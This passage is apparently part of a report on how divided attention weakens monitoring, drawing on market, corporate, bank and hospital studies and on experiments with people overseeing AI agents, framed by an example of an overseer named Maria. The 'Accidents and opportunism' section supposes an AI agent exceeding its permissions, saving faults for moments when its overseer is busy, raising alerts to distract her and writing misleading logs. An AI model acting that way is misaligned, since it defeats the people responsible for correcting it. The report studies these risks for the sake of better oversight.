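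Frederickson and Zolotoy (2016), in *Competing earnings announcements*, found that investors also behave as if they put companies in a queue, with the most visible first. IR Impact's *IR Papers* (2014) describes the test, which used earnings announcements from 1985 to 2006 and measured visibility by media coverage, advertising and the number of analysts. When more visible companies announced on the same day, a company's own news got a weaker immediate response and stronger later drift. The number of less visible companies announcing that day made no difference. Frederickson and Zolotoy found no support for the idea that investors order the queue by how much effort each announcement takes to process.

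It could be sensible for investors to put visible companies first, since those companies' shares may matter more to more people. An overseer who did the same would favour the agent with the most prominent window or the loudest alerts, even if another could cause more damage. But the evidence on visibility is mixed. *Investor Distraction Effect*, a study of the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock markets, confirms that unrelated industries distract more but finds that small companies' announcements distract more than large companies' do. Large companies are usually, though not always, more visible. Timing may matter too. In *When companies report earnings, going first has plenty of upsides*, Vereckey describes research in which companies that reported early in the earnings season got more media attention and trading.

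### The trouble with Fridays

DellaVigna and Pollet looked at a different distraction, the approaching weekend. They compared 8,166 Friday announcements with 135,417 on other weekdays, from January 1995 to June 2006. The published version, DellaVigna and Pollet (2009), gives a 15% lower immediate response on Fridays, a 70% higher delayed response and 8% lower trading volume. (An earlier draft, DellaVigna and Pollet (2005), put the last two figures at 60% and 10%.)

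The 70% figure is a summary of widely varying estimates. In the accepted manuscript, the increase in drift is 56% in a regression on all the announcements and 90% in a simple comparison of the best and worst news. Under the more conventional sorting into tenths, the increase between the top and bottom tenths is smaller and marginally significant at best.

The extra drift became clear only after about 30 trading days, or six weeks, and didn't appear in the first ten. DellaVigna and Pollet suggest that investors may not realise they have missed an announcement until something else makes them look at the company again. If so, when a distraction ends, people don't automatically turn their attention back to what they neglected.

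Friday is also a slow day for earnings announcements, with an average of 69 in the data that Hirshleifer and colleagues used, compared with 152 on Thursday. If competing announcements were the only distraction, Friday's news should get a stronger response than Thursday's.

Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016), in *Are Friday announcements special?*, argue that the Friday effect comes from the companies and not from the day. They first confirmed the basic pattern for five kinds of news: earnings, mergers, dividend changes, share repurchases and new share offerings. They then separated companies that had announced on at least one Friday from those that never had (summarized in Vedrashko, 2016). The market responded less to the Friday announcers on every weekday, whereas the two groups should have received similar responses from Monday to Thursday if Friday itself were responsible. When they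 compared these companies' Friday announcements only with the same companies' announcements on other days, the Friday effect disappeared.

This is a strong objection. A null result might just reflect a smaller sample, but the weaker response from Monday to Thursday is a positive finding that Friday inattention can't explain. DellaVigna and Pollet had acknowledged that they couldn't fully control for differences between companies. Fortunato reached a similar conclusion in a different way in *Friday evening earnings news travel slowly*, a Lisbon thesis using data from 1995 to 2014. The Friday effect appeared only for evening announcements, after the market had closed, and was largely due to differences between companies. The thesis's Portuguese abstract makes one exception, for the weaker immediate response to bad news.

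Company managers may also choose to release bad news when investors are distracted. In *Further evidence on the strategic timing of earnings news*, Michaely, Rubin and Vedrashko (2016) found that the worst news comes out on Friday evenings, and that insiders then trade in the direction of the news. Studies of incidents with AI agents could have the same problem. If an agent is more likely to misbehave when its overseer is busy, comparing busy and quiet periods will not separate the effect of the overseer's neglect from the change in the agent's behaviour.

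The same objection applies to busy days. Companies also choose whether to report on them, and Hirshleifer and colleagues could control only for the differences they could measure. Their result would be more convincing if it passed the test that the Friday effect failed.

### Distractions that companies don't choose

A better test needs a distraction unrelated to the companies. Drake, Gee and Thornock (2015), in *March Market Madness*, used the American college basketball tournament, which millions of people follow every March and which has games during working hours. In data from 2000 to 2012, prices responded less to earnings news released during the tournament. The effect was greater for companies in which institutions such as pension funds owned few shares, which suggests that less sophisticated investors were responsible. The market took 30 to 60 days to correct this weaker response.

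This is probably the best evidence here that distraction itself slows prices, although managers know the tournament dates in advance and March is an unusual month for earnings. In the 1995 to 2004 data, an average day in March had 79 announcements, compared with 195 in April, so companies that report in March may not be typical. Still, it is harder to see why companies that investors always ignore would tend to report during a basketball tournament.

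The kind of news also matters. Friedman, Andrei and Ozel, whose work UCLA Anderson Review describes, found that days dominated by non-financial news distract investors from earnings announcements, while big economic or business news strengthens their response. This resembles the difference between related and unrelated industries, and suggests that an event can raise attention to everything people associate with it.

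### Algorithmic traders and the decline of drift

*Are algorithmic traders distracted?* compares computer programs that trade with other traders on India's National Stock Exchange, whose records show whether each trade came from an algorithmic terminal. The researchers searched the front pages of the *Times of India* from 2004 to 2015 for events that drew national attention but had no direct bearing on company values. They found 333, including 97 in sport and entertainment and 82 natural disasters.

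On days with such events, trading on behalf of clients fell significantly at ordinary terminals but not at algorithmic ones. The results on how traders responded to company news are less clear. In both groups, the balance of buying over selling responded less to good news on distraction days. The estimated drop was larger for algorithmic traders, though less statistically certain. So the programs kept trading, but the study doesn't firmly establish that they used news as well as on other days.

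Automated trading may also have made distraction harder to see in prices. UCLA Anderson Review's *Is Post-Earnings Announcement Drift a Thing?* reports a 2022 finding by Charles Martineau that drift began to disappear from all but the smallest stocks in 2001 and was gone by 2006. Faster electronic trading let people profit from prices that were slow to adjust, and their trades corrected those prices. Two papers accepted for publication in 2025 found that drift still exists. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam, who examined the conflicting findings, thinks much of the disagreement is due to tiny companies that make up about 3% of the market's value. Using data from 2001 to 2024, he found that a drift measure was barely statistically significant with those companies included and not significant without them.

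The busy-day and Friday studies rely mostly on data from before 2006, so their drift figures are not reliable estimates for today's market. Smaller drift today would not necessarily mean that investors had become more attentive. A few fast traders can correct a price while everyone else is distracted, so the price no longer shows how many people missed the news.

### From investors to overseers

Market studies support the idea that competing demands can delay people's response to freely available information, but their percentages don't transfer to overseers. A 20% weaker market response could mean that every investor reacted 20% less, or that a fifth of them ignored the news and the rest reacted fully. The difference matters with a single overseer, because if Maria ignores the refund log, nobody else is there to respond to it.

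Pooling can even hide neglect completely. The closest market equivalent of a quiet channel is a company with no announcement that day. *Aggregate Market Attention Around Earnings Announcements* (2014) finds that trading in such companies rises when more other companies announce earnings, perhaps because those announcements also contain information about them. Yet Schmidt (2015), in *Distracted Institutional Investors*, finds that individual fund managers with many announcing companies in their portfolios were less likely to trade their other stocks. Total trading in the quiet companies can therefore rise even while some fund managers neglect them.

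Investors also have no duty to follow any given company, and if they overlook good news, somebody else can profit by noticing it. An overseer is responsible for particular agents, which should make her more attentive than a casual investor. But nobody profits from reading a log she has left unread, so someone else will read it only if her employer assigns them to.

A market that takes 30 to 60 days to absorb missed news does eventually absorb it, though the delay costs some investors money. Maria's refund agent could do its damage in 48 minutes. If she behaved like the investors in DellaVigna and Pollet's account, she would go back to the refund log only when something else, such as another customer's call, gave her a reason to open it, even though the security problem was over at 8:48.

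## What happens when a monitor's other charge is in trouble

Stock exchange dealers, large shareholders, company directors, bank supervisors and hospital staff each watch several charges, so their position is closer to Maria's. Studies of these groups are more relevant here than share prices, which can't show what one person does when one of several charges suddenly needs attention. Researchers have compared how the other charges fare when one is in trouble and when none is. The comparison is fair only if the trouble affects the others solely by occupying the person who watches them, which is a hard condition to meet.

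### Dealers with several stocks

The New York Stock Exchange used to assign stocks to specialists, dealers who kept trading orderly and bought or sold when nobody else would. One specialist often had several stocks. Corwin and Coughenour (2008), in *Limited Attention and the Allocation of Effort in Securities Trading*, examined individual specialists' portfolios and found that in busy periods specialists concentrated on their most active stocks. Trading in their other stocks became more expensive, and investors less often got "price improvement", a better price than the one displayed, such as paying $20.02 for a share on offer at $20.05.

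During busy periods, trading costs could rise in a specialist's quieter stocks even if the specialist were watching them closely, because news about the whole economy can raise activity and make many stocks riskier to trade at the same time. Grouping stocks by specialist helps separate this effect from that of divided attention, since two quiet stocks face the same market but may belong to specialists with very different workloads.

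Company profit announcements provide cleaner evidence because each is a shock with a date and a single source. In *Earnings announcements and attention constraints*, Chakrabarty and Moulton (2012) looked at stocks that had no announcement but were handled by the same dealer as a stock that did. Those stocks became harder and more costly to trade. The effect was largest when the announced profits were a surprise, and when the announcing company's share price tended to react strongly to profits.

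Chakrabarty and Moulton attribute only half of this effect to attention and the other half to the dealer's inventory, the shares the dealer already holds. A dealer who has just bought a large amount of one stock has taken on risk, and may be less willing to take on more in any stock, however closely they are watching it. Ignoring inventory would have made the effect of distraction look twice as large. Overseers have similar constraints. If Maria calls the shop's only engineer to deal with the security alert, a fault in the refund agent will have to wait, even if she spots it at once.

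The exchange later automated more of its trading. Chakrabarty and Moulton found that this reduced the effect of limited attention, even though each dealer then had more stocks to look after. Other market changes over the same years may have contributed, but the result suggests that the number of charges is a poor measure of workload, and that the number of decisions each one requires probably matters more.

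### Shareholders with a crisis elsewhere

A manager, unlike a stock, can respond to being neglected. Large institutional investors, such as mutual funds, monitor the managers of the companies they own by questioning them, voting at shareholder meetings and threatening to sell. *Distracted Shareholders and Corporate Actions* (Kempf, Manconi and Spalt, 2014) cites a survey in which three quarters of institutions said that lack of time was the most common obstacle to engaging with companies.

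Nobody can observe a fund manager's attention directly, so Kempf and colleagues inferred it from the rest of the fund's portfolio. They divided American companies into 12 industries and treated the industries with the best and worst returns in each quarter as the ones grabbing attention. A company's distraction score is then

D = Σ (investor's weight in the company) × (share of that investor's portfolio in another industry) × (1 if that industry had an extreme quarter, 0 if not)

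The sum runs over all the company's institutional investors and all industries except its own. The weights and portfolio shares come from the end of the previous quarter, so the investors' reaction to the shock can't change them.

Suppose a software company has two institutional investors, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first has 30% of its portfolio in banks and the second has 5%. If banks have the worst quarter of any industry, and neither investor owns anything in the best one, the company's score is 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.05, or 0.20. A rival software company whose investors own no bank shares scores zero. The comparison is between these two companies, which face the same software market in the same quarter.

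The data covered 21,872 companies and 6,207 institutions from 1980 to 2010. In a summary of the finished paper, Manconi, Kempf and Spalt (2016) first check that the score reflects attention. When the score was high, investors and analysts asked fewer questions on earnings calls. Institutions were also less likely to put proposals to shareholder meetings or make big changes to their portfolios.

Managers also bought more companies when their shareholders were distracted. A one-standard-deviation increase in the distraction score (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) raised the probability of an acquisition by 29%, so about 129 companies made one for every 100 that otherwise would have. The extra deals were mostly purchases in unrelated lines of business, which give a manager a bigger and more stable company to run but often do little for its owners. In the 2014 draft,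 companies that announced acquisitions while their shareholders were distracted underperformed by 9.8% over the next three years, after adjustment for risk.

The main threat to this result is that a banking crisis might affect the first software company in some other way. For instance, its investors may have lost money on banks and had to sell their software shares, or the company may do more business with banks than its rival does. Kempf and colleagues compared companies within the same industry and quarter, and their results also held when they allowed for permanent differences between companies. Forced selling is a less complete explanation because their score counts booms as well as slumps. The companies held by bank-heavy investors may still have differed in some way that mattered only in extreme quarters.

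### Did managers notice?

Share options are better evidence than bad acquisitions that managers take advantage of distracted shareholders, because bad acquisitions could be honest mistakes that an attentive shareholder would have caught. An option gives a chief executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the price on the day of the grant, so a grant on the day of the month's lowest price is worth more. Researchers call such a grant "lucky", though managers can arrange the timing. Kempf and colleagues found that a one-standard-deviation increase in distraction raised the chance of a lucky grant by 42%. There is no obvious innocent reason for grants to coincide with low share prices more often when shareholders are busy with banks. According to the 2016 summary, boards were also less likely to fire chief executives for bad performance when shareholders were distracted.

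This is good evidence of opportunism, but it doesn't show whether managers knew that nobody was watching. Kempf and colleagues suggest that a chief executive might notice fewer critical questions and phone calls, or read that everyone is worried about banks. But they point out that their results don't require managers to notice. If managers are always pushing for deals that suit them, and attentive shareholders block some, more will get through whenever shareholders are distracted.

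Some outsiders do seem to notice when shareholders are distracted. *Institutional Investor Attention, Agency Conflicts, and the Cost of Debt* (El Ghoul and colleagues, 2022) used the same distraction score and found that companies with distracted shareholders paid more to borrow, especially when they had powerful chief executives. The effect came mainly from institutions that held both a company's shares and its debt. These lenders were partly observing themselves, so the finding is weaker evidence about what a manager can see.

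### Company directors

A second layer of oversight is less of a safeguard if its diligence depends on the first layer paying attention. *Monitoring the Monitor* (Liu, Low and colleagues, 2019) found that boards of directors often fail to compensate when shareholders are distracted. Distracted institutional shareholders were less likely to discipline ineffective directors, and independent directors, who have no other ties to the company, then monitored it less well. Companies also appointed more ineffective directors.

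*How Valuable are Independent Directors?* (Masulis and Zhang, 2018) compared companies that had more and fewer independent directors distracted by serious events outside the company. About 20% of independent directors were significantly distracted in a typical year. These directors went to fewer meetings, traded the company's shares less often and were more likely to resign. Their companies lost value, performed worse, made less profitable acquisitions and produced less reliable accounts. The damage was greater when the distracted directors had key monitoring roles.

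The sample contained 93,665 director-years, according to Cambridge Judge Business School, and the average board had nine directors, seven of them independent. If each of those seven has a 20% chance of being distracted in a given year, regardless of whether the others are, then 79% of boards will have at least one distracted director. So a board, or a team of overseers, can't plan on everyone being available, even in an ordinary year.

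A director's outside troubles could coincide with the company's own if a slump in one industry caused both. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because distraction among affiliated directors, who have ties to the company, did not have the same effects, and a shared slump should have shown up there too. But boards have few affiliated directors, so an effect among them would be harder to detect. It's also unclear how much of the harm comes from lost monitoring. Directors also give advice, and a poor acquisition may result more from the loss of that advice than from the loss of scrutiny. The decline in accounting quality is closer to a failure of oversight.

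### Bank supervisors

The Federal Reserve records how many hours its supervisors spend on each bank, so researchers can measure shifts in attention directly instead of inferring them from outcomes. In a post on the New York Fed's blog, Eisenbach (2016) reports that when distressed banks need more hours, supervisors take those hours from small banks and leave their attention to large banks unchanged.

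The effect of the missing hours is harder to measure because supervisors spend more time on banks that look risky, so a simple comparison would make supervision seem to cause risk. *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2021) addresses this with a structural model, a set of equations for how supervisors allocate their hours and how those hours affect risk. The paper fits the model to the records and uses it to calculate what would have happened with different resources. It finds that supervision reduced risk and that limits on hours had large effects. The estimated shadow price of an hour, which is the value of having one more, showed that resources were tight around the 2008 financial crisis.

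After 2008, supervisors moved hours towards the largest banks, which raised the average risk across all banks. The move may still have been right, because the failure of a very large bank can bring down others. Eisenbach and colleagues found that supervisors gave large banks more weight than was proportional to their size. Maria made the same kind of trade-off when she left the refunds unmonitored.

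These conclusions depend on how accurate the model's equations are, though the finding that small banks lose hours depends less on the model than the estimates of risk do. A financial crisis is also a poor example of an unrelated shock, because banks often get into trouble for the same reason.

### Patients on the same ward

In a research letter published in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2016, Samuel Volchenboum and colleagues studied 83,723 adult admissions to 13 wards at the University of Chicago between 2009 and 2013. Each ward had about 20 beds and, on average, one nurse for every four patients, according to RT Magazine. The researchers looked at whether a patient's cardiac arrest, transfer to intensive care or death was followed within six hours by another patient's cardiac arrest or transfer to intensive care on the same ward.

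| Events on the ward in the previous six hours | Arrests or transfers among other patients, per 1,000 six-hour periods | Increase before adjustment | Increase after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.6 | – | – |
| One | 5.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| More than one | 7.1 | 3.5 | 1.9 |

Adjusting for differences between patients and circumstances removed more than half of the increase after a single event. UChicago Medicine's *The neighborhood effect* reports that the odds still rose by 18% after one event and by 53% after more than one. Anstett, a doctor who reviewed the study, gives a margin of error of 7% to 31% for the 18% figure and notes that overall mortality was no different. The absolute effect is small, since 0.6 per 1,000 on a full ward with 19 other patients comes to one additional emergency for about every 90 critical events.

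Even that estimate may overstate distraction, because short staffing could produce the same pattern. In an invented example, half of all shifts are well staffed, and each patient has a 2 in 1,000 risk of an emergency per six hours. The other half are short-staffed, and the risk is 6 in 1,000. Nobody is ever distracted. An emergency is much more likely on a short-staffed shift, so when one happens on a 20-bed ward, there is about a 74% chance that the shift is short-staffed. If staffing stays the same for the next six hours, the other patients' risk is about 5.0 per 1,000 after an emergency and 3.9 otherwise, even though the emergency itself does not affect them.

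Illness can have the same effect when an infection spreads through a ward or the hospital puts its sickest patients together. Adjusting for each patient's condition helps only as far as the records capture it.

Transfers to intensive care are also an ambiguous outcome, because staff decide who is transferred. After an emergency, they may watch the other patients more closely and transfer some they would otherwise have kept on the ward, in which case a rise in transfers means that attention increased. Data from five Toronto hospitals, covering 118,529 stays between 2010 and 2017, give some reason to suspect this. After one critical event, the odds that another patient on the ward would go to intensive care rose by 67%, but the odds of death rose by only 8%, which could easily be chance. Emergencies on other wards in the same hospital made no difference, which makes a hospital-wide cause, such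 as a wave of flu, less likely but doesn't rule out a short-staffed ward.

In the University of Chicago's intensive care unit for children, by contrast, the odds of a critical event among the other children were 18% lower in the six hours after an emergency. The difference had gone by 18 hours. Intensive care units have more nurses per patient than ordinary wards, so they may be able to handle an emergency without neglecting other patients, and the alarm may make staff more vigilant with everyone. The result could also be chance, since nobody had predicted it. But it is a reason not to assume that an incident always takes attention from the quiet channels, since it might increase the attention they get when enough people are on duty.

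The two accounts of the Chicago ward study differ about nights, when fewer staff are present. UChicago Medicine says that risks were slightly higher after a night-time event, while Anstett says that the increase at night was not statistically significant. Both could be true, since a larger estimate based on fewer cases can be less certain. The study offers little support for the idea that distraction is much worse with fewer staff.

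### Which charges lose attention, and for how long

| Watcher | Who loses attention | Time scale of the evidence | Evidence that the watched take advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock exchange dealers | Less active stocks | Busy trading periods, announcements | Not tested |
| Institutional shareholders | Companies outside the industry in the news | Quarters | Strong, from lucky option grants |
| Company directors | Companies whose directors have trouble elsewhere | Years | Suggestive, from worse accounts |
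| Bank supervisors | Small banks | The 2008 crisis and the years after | Can't be separated from other risk |
| Hospital staff | Possibly the other patients on the ward | Six hours | None, and no reason to expect any |

The behavior of the dealers and the bank supervisors fits rational inattention best. Both kept their attention where the most was happening or the most was at stake, and took it from the rest. But the equal-loss rule depends on expected loss, which size and activity predict imperfectly. An agent that makes one large payment a day would look as inactive as a rarely traded stock, so a monitor guided by activity might neglect it despite the size of the payment.

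The time scales in these studies reflect the data more than how long people stay distracted. Portfolio reports come out every quarter, so we can't tell from the shareholder study whether a fund manager lost interest in a company for three months or for a week. Six-hour periods are the closest match to an incident with AI agents, but they are still too long to show whether attention came back as soon as the emergency ended. Matthew Churpek, one of the Chicago researchers, recommends that doctors routinely check on the other patients after an emergency, according to UChicago Medicine.

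### Accidents and opportunism

A hospital patient gets worse regardless of who is watching, but a manager's behavior may depend on who is watching. An AI agent could cause harm in either way, and the harm from neglecting it depends heavily on which.

Maria misses 1 in 16 faults in her refund log at ordinary times and all of them during an incident. Suppose that incidents take up 2% of her time and that the agent commits 1,000 faults over a long period. If the faults are accidents, about 20 happen during incidents, and she misses all of those plus about 61 of the other 980, for a total of about 81. If the agent saves every fault for an incident, she misses all 1,000.

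If someone read the log throughout every incident as carefully as Maria does on an ordinary evening, missed accidental faults would fall only from 81 to about 63, while missed opportunistic faults would fall from 1,000 to 63. So an employer with rare incidents can reasonably worry more about the quality of everyday checks if faults are accidental. But if agents might wait for an incident before causing a fault, the rarity of incidents is not a reason to worry less about them.

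Kempf and colleagues' other explanation, in which managers push for bad deals all the time, falls between accident and deliberate timing. An agent that keeps trying to exceed its permissions to finish its task will succeed more often when Maria is busy, even if it has no information about her. Its successes will rise in the same proportions as the accidents. The shareholder study can't separate this from deliberate timing because it counts only the deals that managers announced, not the ones that shareholders talked them out of. An employer could do better by keeping an independent record of every attempt, including the blocked ones. If attempts stay level during incidents but more of them succeed, the overseer's absence is enough to explain the change. If attempts increase, the agent may be responding to her absence, or it may share a fault with the agent that set off the incident.

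To time an action to a lapse in oversight, an agent needs some sign that the overseer is busy, and an approval queue can provide one. A chief executive whose shareholders are distracted hears fewer questions. Similarly, an agent whose requests usually get an answer in a minute may wait forty. A software executive can't start a banking crisis to distract shareholders, but an agent that can raise alerts could, in principle, distract its overseer. The studies of managers show that people in a comparable position take advantage of a lapse, but they provide no estimate of how often an AI agent would.

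Churpek's check after the emergency works well for accidents if the damage can still be reversed by then. It is a weaker defence against an agent that acts during the incident and also writes the log Maria will read afterwards.

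## Experiments on people supervising machines and AI agents

In an experiment, researchers can plant a fault, decide when it appears and record who notices it. Hospital records can show that a second patient got worse soon after a first, but not what the nurses were looking at in between. Psychologists have studied people watching instrument panels since the 1950s, and a few research groups have recently begun running similar experiments with AI agents. The instrument studies have people watch many simple displays. The agent studies use more realistic faults but mostly give each person a single agent to watch, so neither kind quite matches what happened to Maria's refund log.

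### How often people look at each display

Someone monitoring a panel of dials can read only one at a time, so they have to switch between them. In *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers*, a study for NASA, Senders, Elkind and colleagues (1966) tested the theory that how often a person looks at a dial depends on how fast the dial changes.

The rule comes from communications engineering. If the fastest fluctuation in a signal repeats W times a minute, slightly more than 2W evenly spaced readings a minute are enough to reconstruct the whole signal. A dial whose fastest swing up and back takes 20 seconds has a W of 3, so it needs about six looks a minute. If each look at dial i takes dᵢ minutes, one person can keep up with the whole panel only when

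Σ 2Wᵢdᵢ ≤ 1

Checking three dials six times a minute each, at two seconds a look, takes 36 seconds of every minute. Checking six dials at the same rate would take 72 seconds, so the person would miss some changes however well they organised their checks.

Senders and colleagues concluded that their results strongly supported the theory's simple predictions about how often and how long people look at each instrument, and which one they look at next. They also proposed refining the theory so that the wait before the next look depends on the last reading. For example, people would look again sooner at a pressure gauge close to its limit than at one in the middle of its range.

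Maria checks each of her channels once every twelve minutes. By this rule, that is just about often enough to follow changes that take at least 24 minutes to come and go, and a five-minute fault could start and finish between two checks. A dial would no longer show that fault, but a refund log keeps its earlier lines, so she can still find the fault later if she goes back and reads the lines she missed.

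### What else draws the eye

People don't look only where things change fastest. The SEEV model, named after salience, effort, expectancy and value, combines four influences, and Gore, Hooey and colleagues (2009) describe how simulation software uses it to predict where an operator will look. In a simple additive form, the pull of a display is

s × salience − f × effort + x × expectancy + v × value

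where s, f, x and v are weights. Salience is how conspicuous the display is. Effort is what it takes to look there, such as turning the head or opening another window. Expectancy is how often the display has something new to show, which covers the rate of change in Senders's theory. Value is how much the information matters.

Someone who monitored perfectly would direct their attention by expectancy and value, which together correspond roughly to *a* in the rational inattention model, and would consider effort only because it takes time. Salience would matter only if designers had made the most important displays the most conspicuous. The model therefore suggests that real people will look too much at things that flash and too little at things that are awkward to reach. Maria's refund log doesn't flash, is in a separate window and has rarely shown anything unusual.

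An extended version, N-SEEV, also predicts how many eye movements someone will make before looking at a new event. In *N-SEEV*, Steelman, McCarley and colleagues (2009) reported that the model closely fit pilots' scanning and noticing times in preliminary tests. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009) then tested it against 25 studies of how often pilots missed unexpected events that mattered for safety. They point out that many air accidents happened partly because somebody failed to notice an inconspicuous, unexpected event away from the centre of their gaze. A quiet channel is also low in both salience and expectancy.

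The model describes attention in a cockpit better than attention across many AI agents. Cockpit instruments stay in the same place, and pilots spend years learning what each one usually does. Someone overseeing agents may rearrange her windows several times a day, and an agent she started this morning has no track record on which to base her expectations.

### Tunnelling, overlap and complacency

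Attentional tunnelling means staying on one display or problem for longer than its importance justifies. To show that an overseer was tunnelling, researchers would have to show that she could have done better by looking away. The time she spent on one display isn't enough to prove it. Maria spent 48 minutes on the security feed and none on anything else, but that was her best allocation with 3 bits of capacity.

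Missed events can also have several causes. A pilot may miss a warning because they are absorbed in another instrument, because the warning is faint, or because they look straight at it without noticing the change. The miss rates that Wickens and colleagues used can therefore show that people often miss unexpected events, but not that tunnelling was the reason.

Attention can also run short because two demands arrive together. Senders and colleagues suggested using queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, to calculate how often this will happen. If one person controls four uncrewed aircraft, and each needs attention 10% of the time at random moments, at least two will need it at once about 5% of the time. With eight aircraft the figure is 19%, so doubling the number of aircraft more than triples the overlap. Even these figures are too low, because an aircraft that has to wait is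 still waiting when the next one needs attention. If a single fault affects several aircraft, the demands will bunch together even more. The same is true of AI agents, which is one reason average workload is a poor guide to the fan-out.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied what psychologists call automation-induced complacency, a lapse in monitoring that can happen without an emergency. People in a flight simulation had to notice when an automated monitoring system failed. When this was their only task, they did it very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. When they also had manual tasks to do, they did worse, particularly if the automation's reliability had stayed constant.

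Rational inattention also predicts that a busy person will soon cut back on checking a system that has rarely failed, so "complacency" may not be a fault of character. A low detection rate can't show whether participants cut back too far. In the simulator, the weakness appeared only when people were busy, so an employer who tests overseers on a quiet day may find nothing wrong.

### Finding faults that pass the tests

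Faults in an AI agent's work can be much harder to spot than a failed instrument reading, which is usually easy to recognise. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) planted faults in a coding agent's output and counted how many of them participants found. The 36 participants, who all knew at least the basics of the programming language Python, each completed six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In two others, it failed automatic checks, and a comment explained why. In the remaining two, it contained a silent defect, a mistake that the checks didn't catch.

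The silent defects were small and specific. In one task, the agent had to merge overlapping class times but used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than", so it also merged back-to-back classes. In another, it had to total each member's charges but ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the refund mistake by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should total zero. Rerunning the supplied example might not reveal it.

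The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code was right, but participants still fixed only 28 of 71 silent defects (39%).

| What the participant did | Silent defects |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible but different fault | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but misread it | 5 |
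| Recognised the defect but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed it | 28 |

Only six of the 43 failures came from people who did nothing beyond what the task required. In 23 cases, people did extra work that had little chance of exposing the defect, such as asking the agent to check its own code. A manager reviewing a record of their activity would see careful people running tests. Among the four possible failures at Maria's shop, most of these cases fit misjudgement rather than neglect, because nothing else was competing for the participants' attention.

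A different choice of tasks could have produced a figure much higher or lower than 39%, because only one participant in twelve fixed the timetable defect, while nine in twelve fixed the refund defect. The 39% therefore can't be taken as a general detection rate for people overseeing agents. The rate also rose with skill, from 17% of silent defects among beginners to 39% among intermediate programmers and 57% among advanced ones, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference, so regular users can't assume that practice alone has made them good at checking.

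### Why confidence didn't track detection

After each task, participants rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the code met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where a silent defect survived, they gave a 4 or a 5. In the first round of tasks, average confidence was 4.30 when people had fixed the defect and 4.12 when they hadn't. Dissanayake and colleagues then showed participants their results, but in the second round the people who missed defects were still nearly as confident as those who fixed them.

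Someone who tests the wrong thing and someone who tests the right thing and repairs the code both see a test pass, so both have a reason to feel sure. One participant explained that when the checks and test cases passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Confidence could distinguish the two groups only if people knew which faults their tests couldn't reveal, and the unsuccessful participants didn't know this.

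People's ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher (out of 5) for the one they fixed. The ratings were useful only for comparing checks by the same person, because someone who always gave high ratings wasn't necessarily more careful than someone who always gave low ones. Finding a defect may also make people feel that they have been thorough, in which case the rating would be no use as an early warning.

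Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they found the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Part of the difference is the time it takes to repair the code. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the tasks where they found the defect, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. An employer who used keystrokes to measure overseers' attention could therefore reward the people who miss defects.

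The researchers also tracked participants' eyes, but the results were disappointing. Overall, people who found the defect moved their eyes less often than those who missed it. The pattern partly reversed among the 16 people who found one defect and missed another. They fixed their gaze on slightly more points per minute in the task where they succeeded. Models such as SEEV can predict which window an overseer looks at, but where she looks doesn't show whether she has understood what is in it.

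### After a visible failure

In a result directly relevant to the period after an incident, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. An obvious failure may make people more careful, but a single success may be enough to make them relax again.

The evidence for this is weak, since the 1 in 11 figure comes from only six people and the tasks differed in difficulty. Participants also did no better overall on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one. If the effect is real, it resembles the pattern in the Chicago intensive care unit for children, where the other patients had fewer emergencies in the hours after one patient had an emergency. For Maria, the best time to go through the neglected logs would then be straight after the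 security incident, before an uneventful half hour has restored her trust in everything else.

### What developers do when they can't read everything

Laboratory participants have to check each piece of work before moving on. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) examines what happens in ordinary jobs, using interviews with 17 developers in July and August 2025. Nearly all were experienced programmers, and 12 worked for Microsoft, as did the researchers. Interviews depend on what people remember and are willing to admit, so they can't provide a detection rate, but they show which parts of the job people skip.

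The developers did much of their oversight before the agent started. They restricted what it could delete, wrote standing instructions for it and drafted a plan with it. They rarely watched it work, and most never looked at its reasoning unless prompted. Those who noticed a problem partway through often did so because the agent was taking unusually long.

When they reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts:

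- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had actually done.
- They treated passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed code, summaries and explanations for anything that looked wrong.
- They trusted the agent when they were working in an unfamiliar language or with unfamiliar tools.

Dhanorkar and colleagues don't regard these practices as laziness, because nobody could keep up with agents by checking everything. How closely people checked also varied with the stakes. One developer read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system, while another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes.

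Every silent defect in the Python experiment passed the supplied checks, which shows how the second shortcut can go wrong. The fourth shortcut is harder to guard against. One developer, who had not known the programming language Go a month earlier, released a feature written in it after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit". Reading every line is about as much attention as anyone can give, but it doesn't supply the knowledge needed to spot a mistake. Another developer gave the same job to two different agents and felt safer when they agreed. Such agreement is much less useful if the agents tend to make the same mistakes.

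A developer who never watches agents at work can't watch them any less during an incident, so not watching them then is poor oversight but not neglect. For this developer, an incident is more likely to do damage afterwards, when several finished jobs are waiting and there is less time to review each one.

The interviews are also old by the standards of this field. The developers mostly gave agents small tasks, so it was reasonable to wait for the result. People who now hand over a day's work at a time risk more by checking only at the end.

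### Waiting for one agent

People may keep thinking about an agent after they turn to something else. In *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*, Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) studied waits of about a minute for an agent, which people find hard to use well. In their preliminary interviews with 12 daily users of agents, 10 said they often watched the agent in case it made a mistake, and 11 said they switched to other work. One said they missed the end of a run "all the time", even when watching for it.

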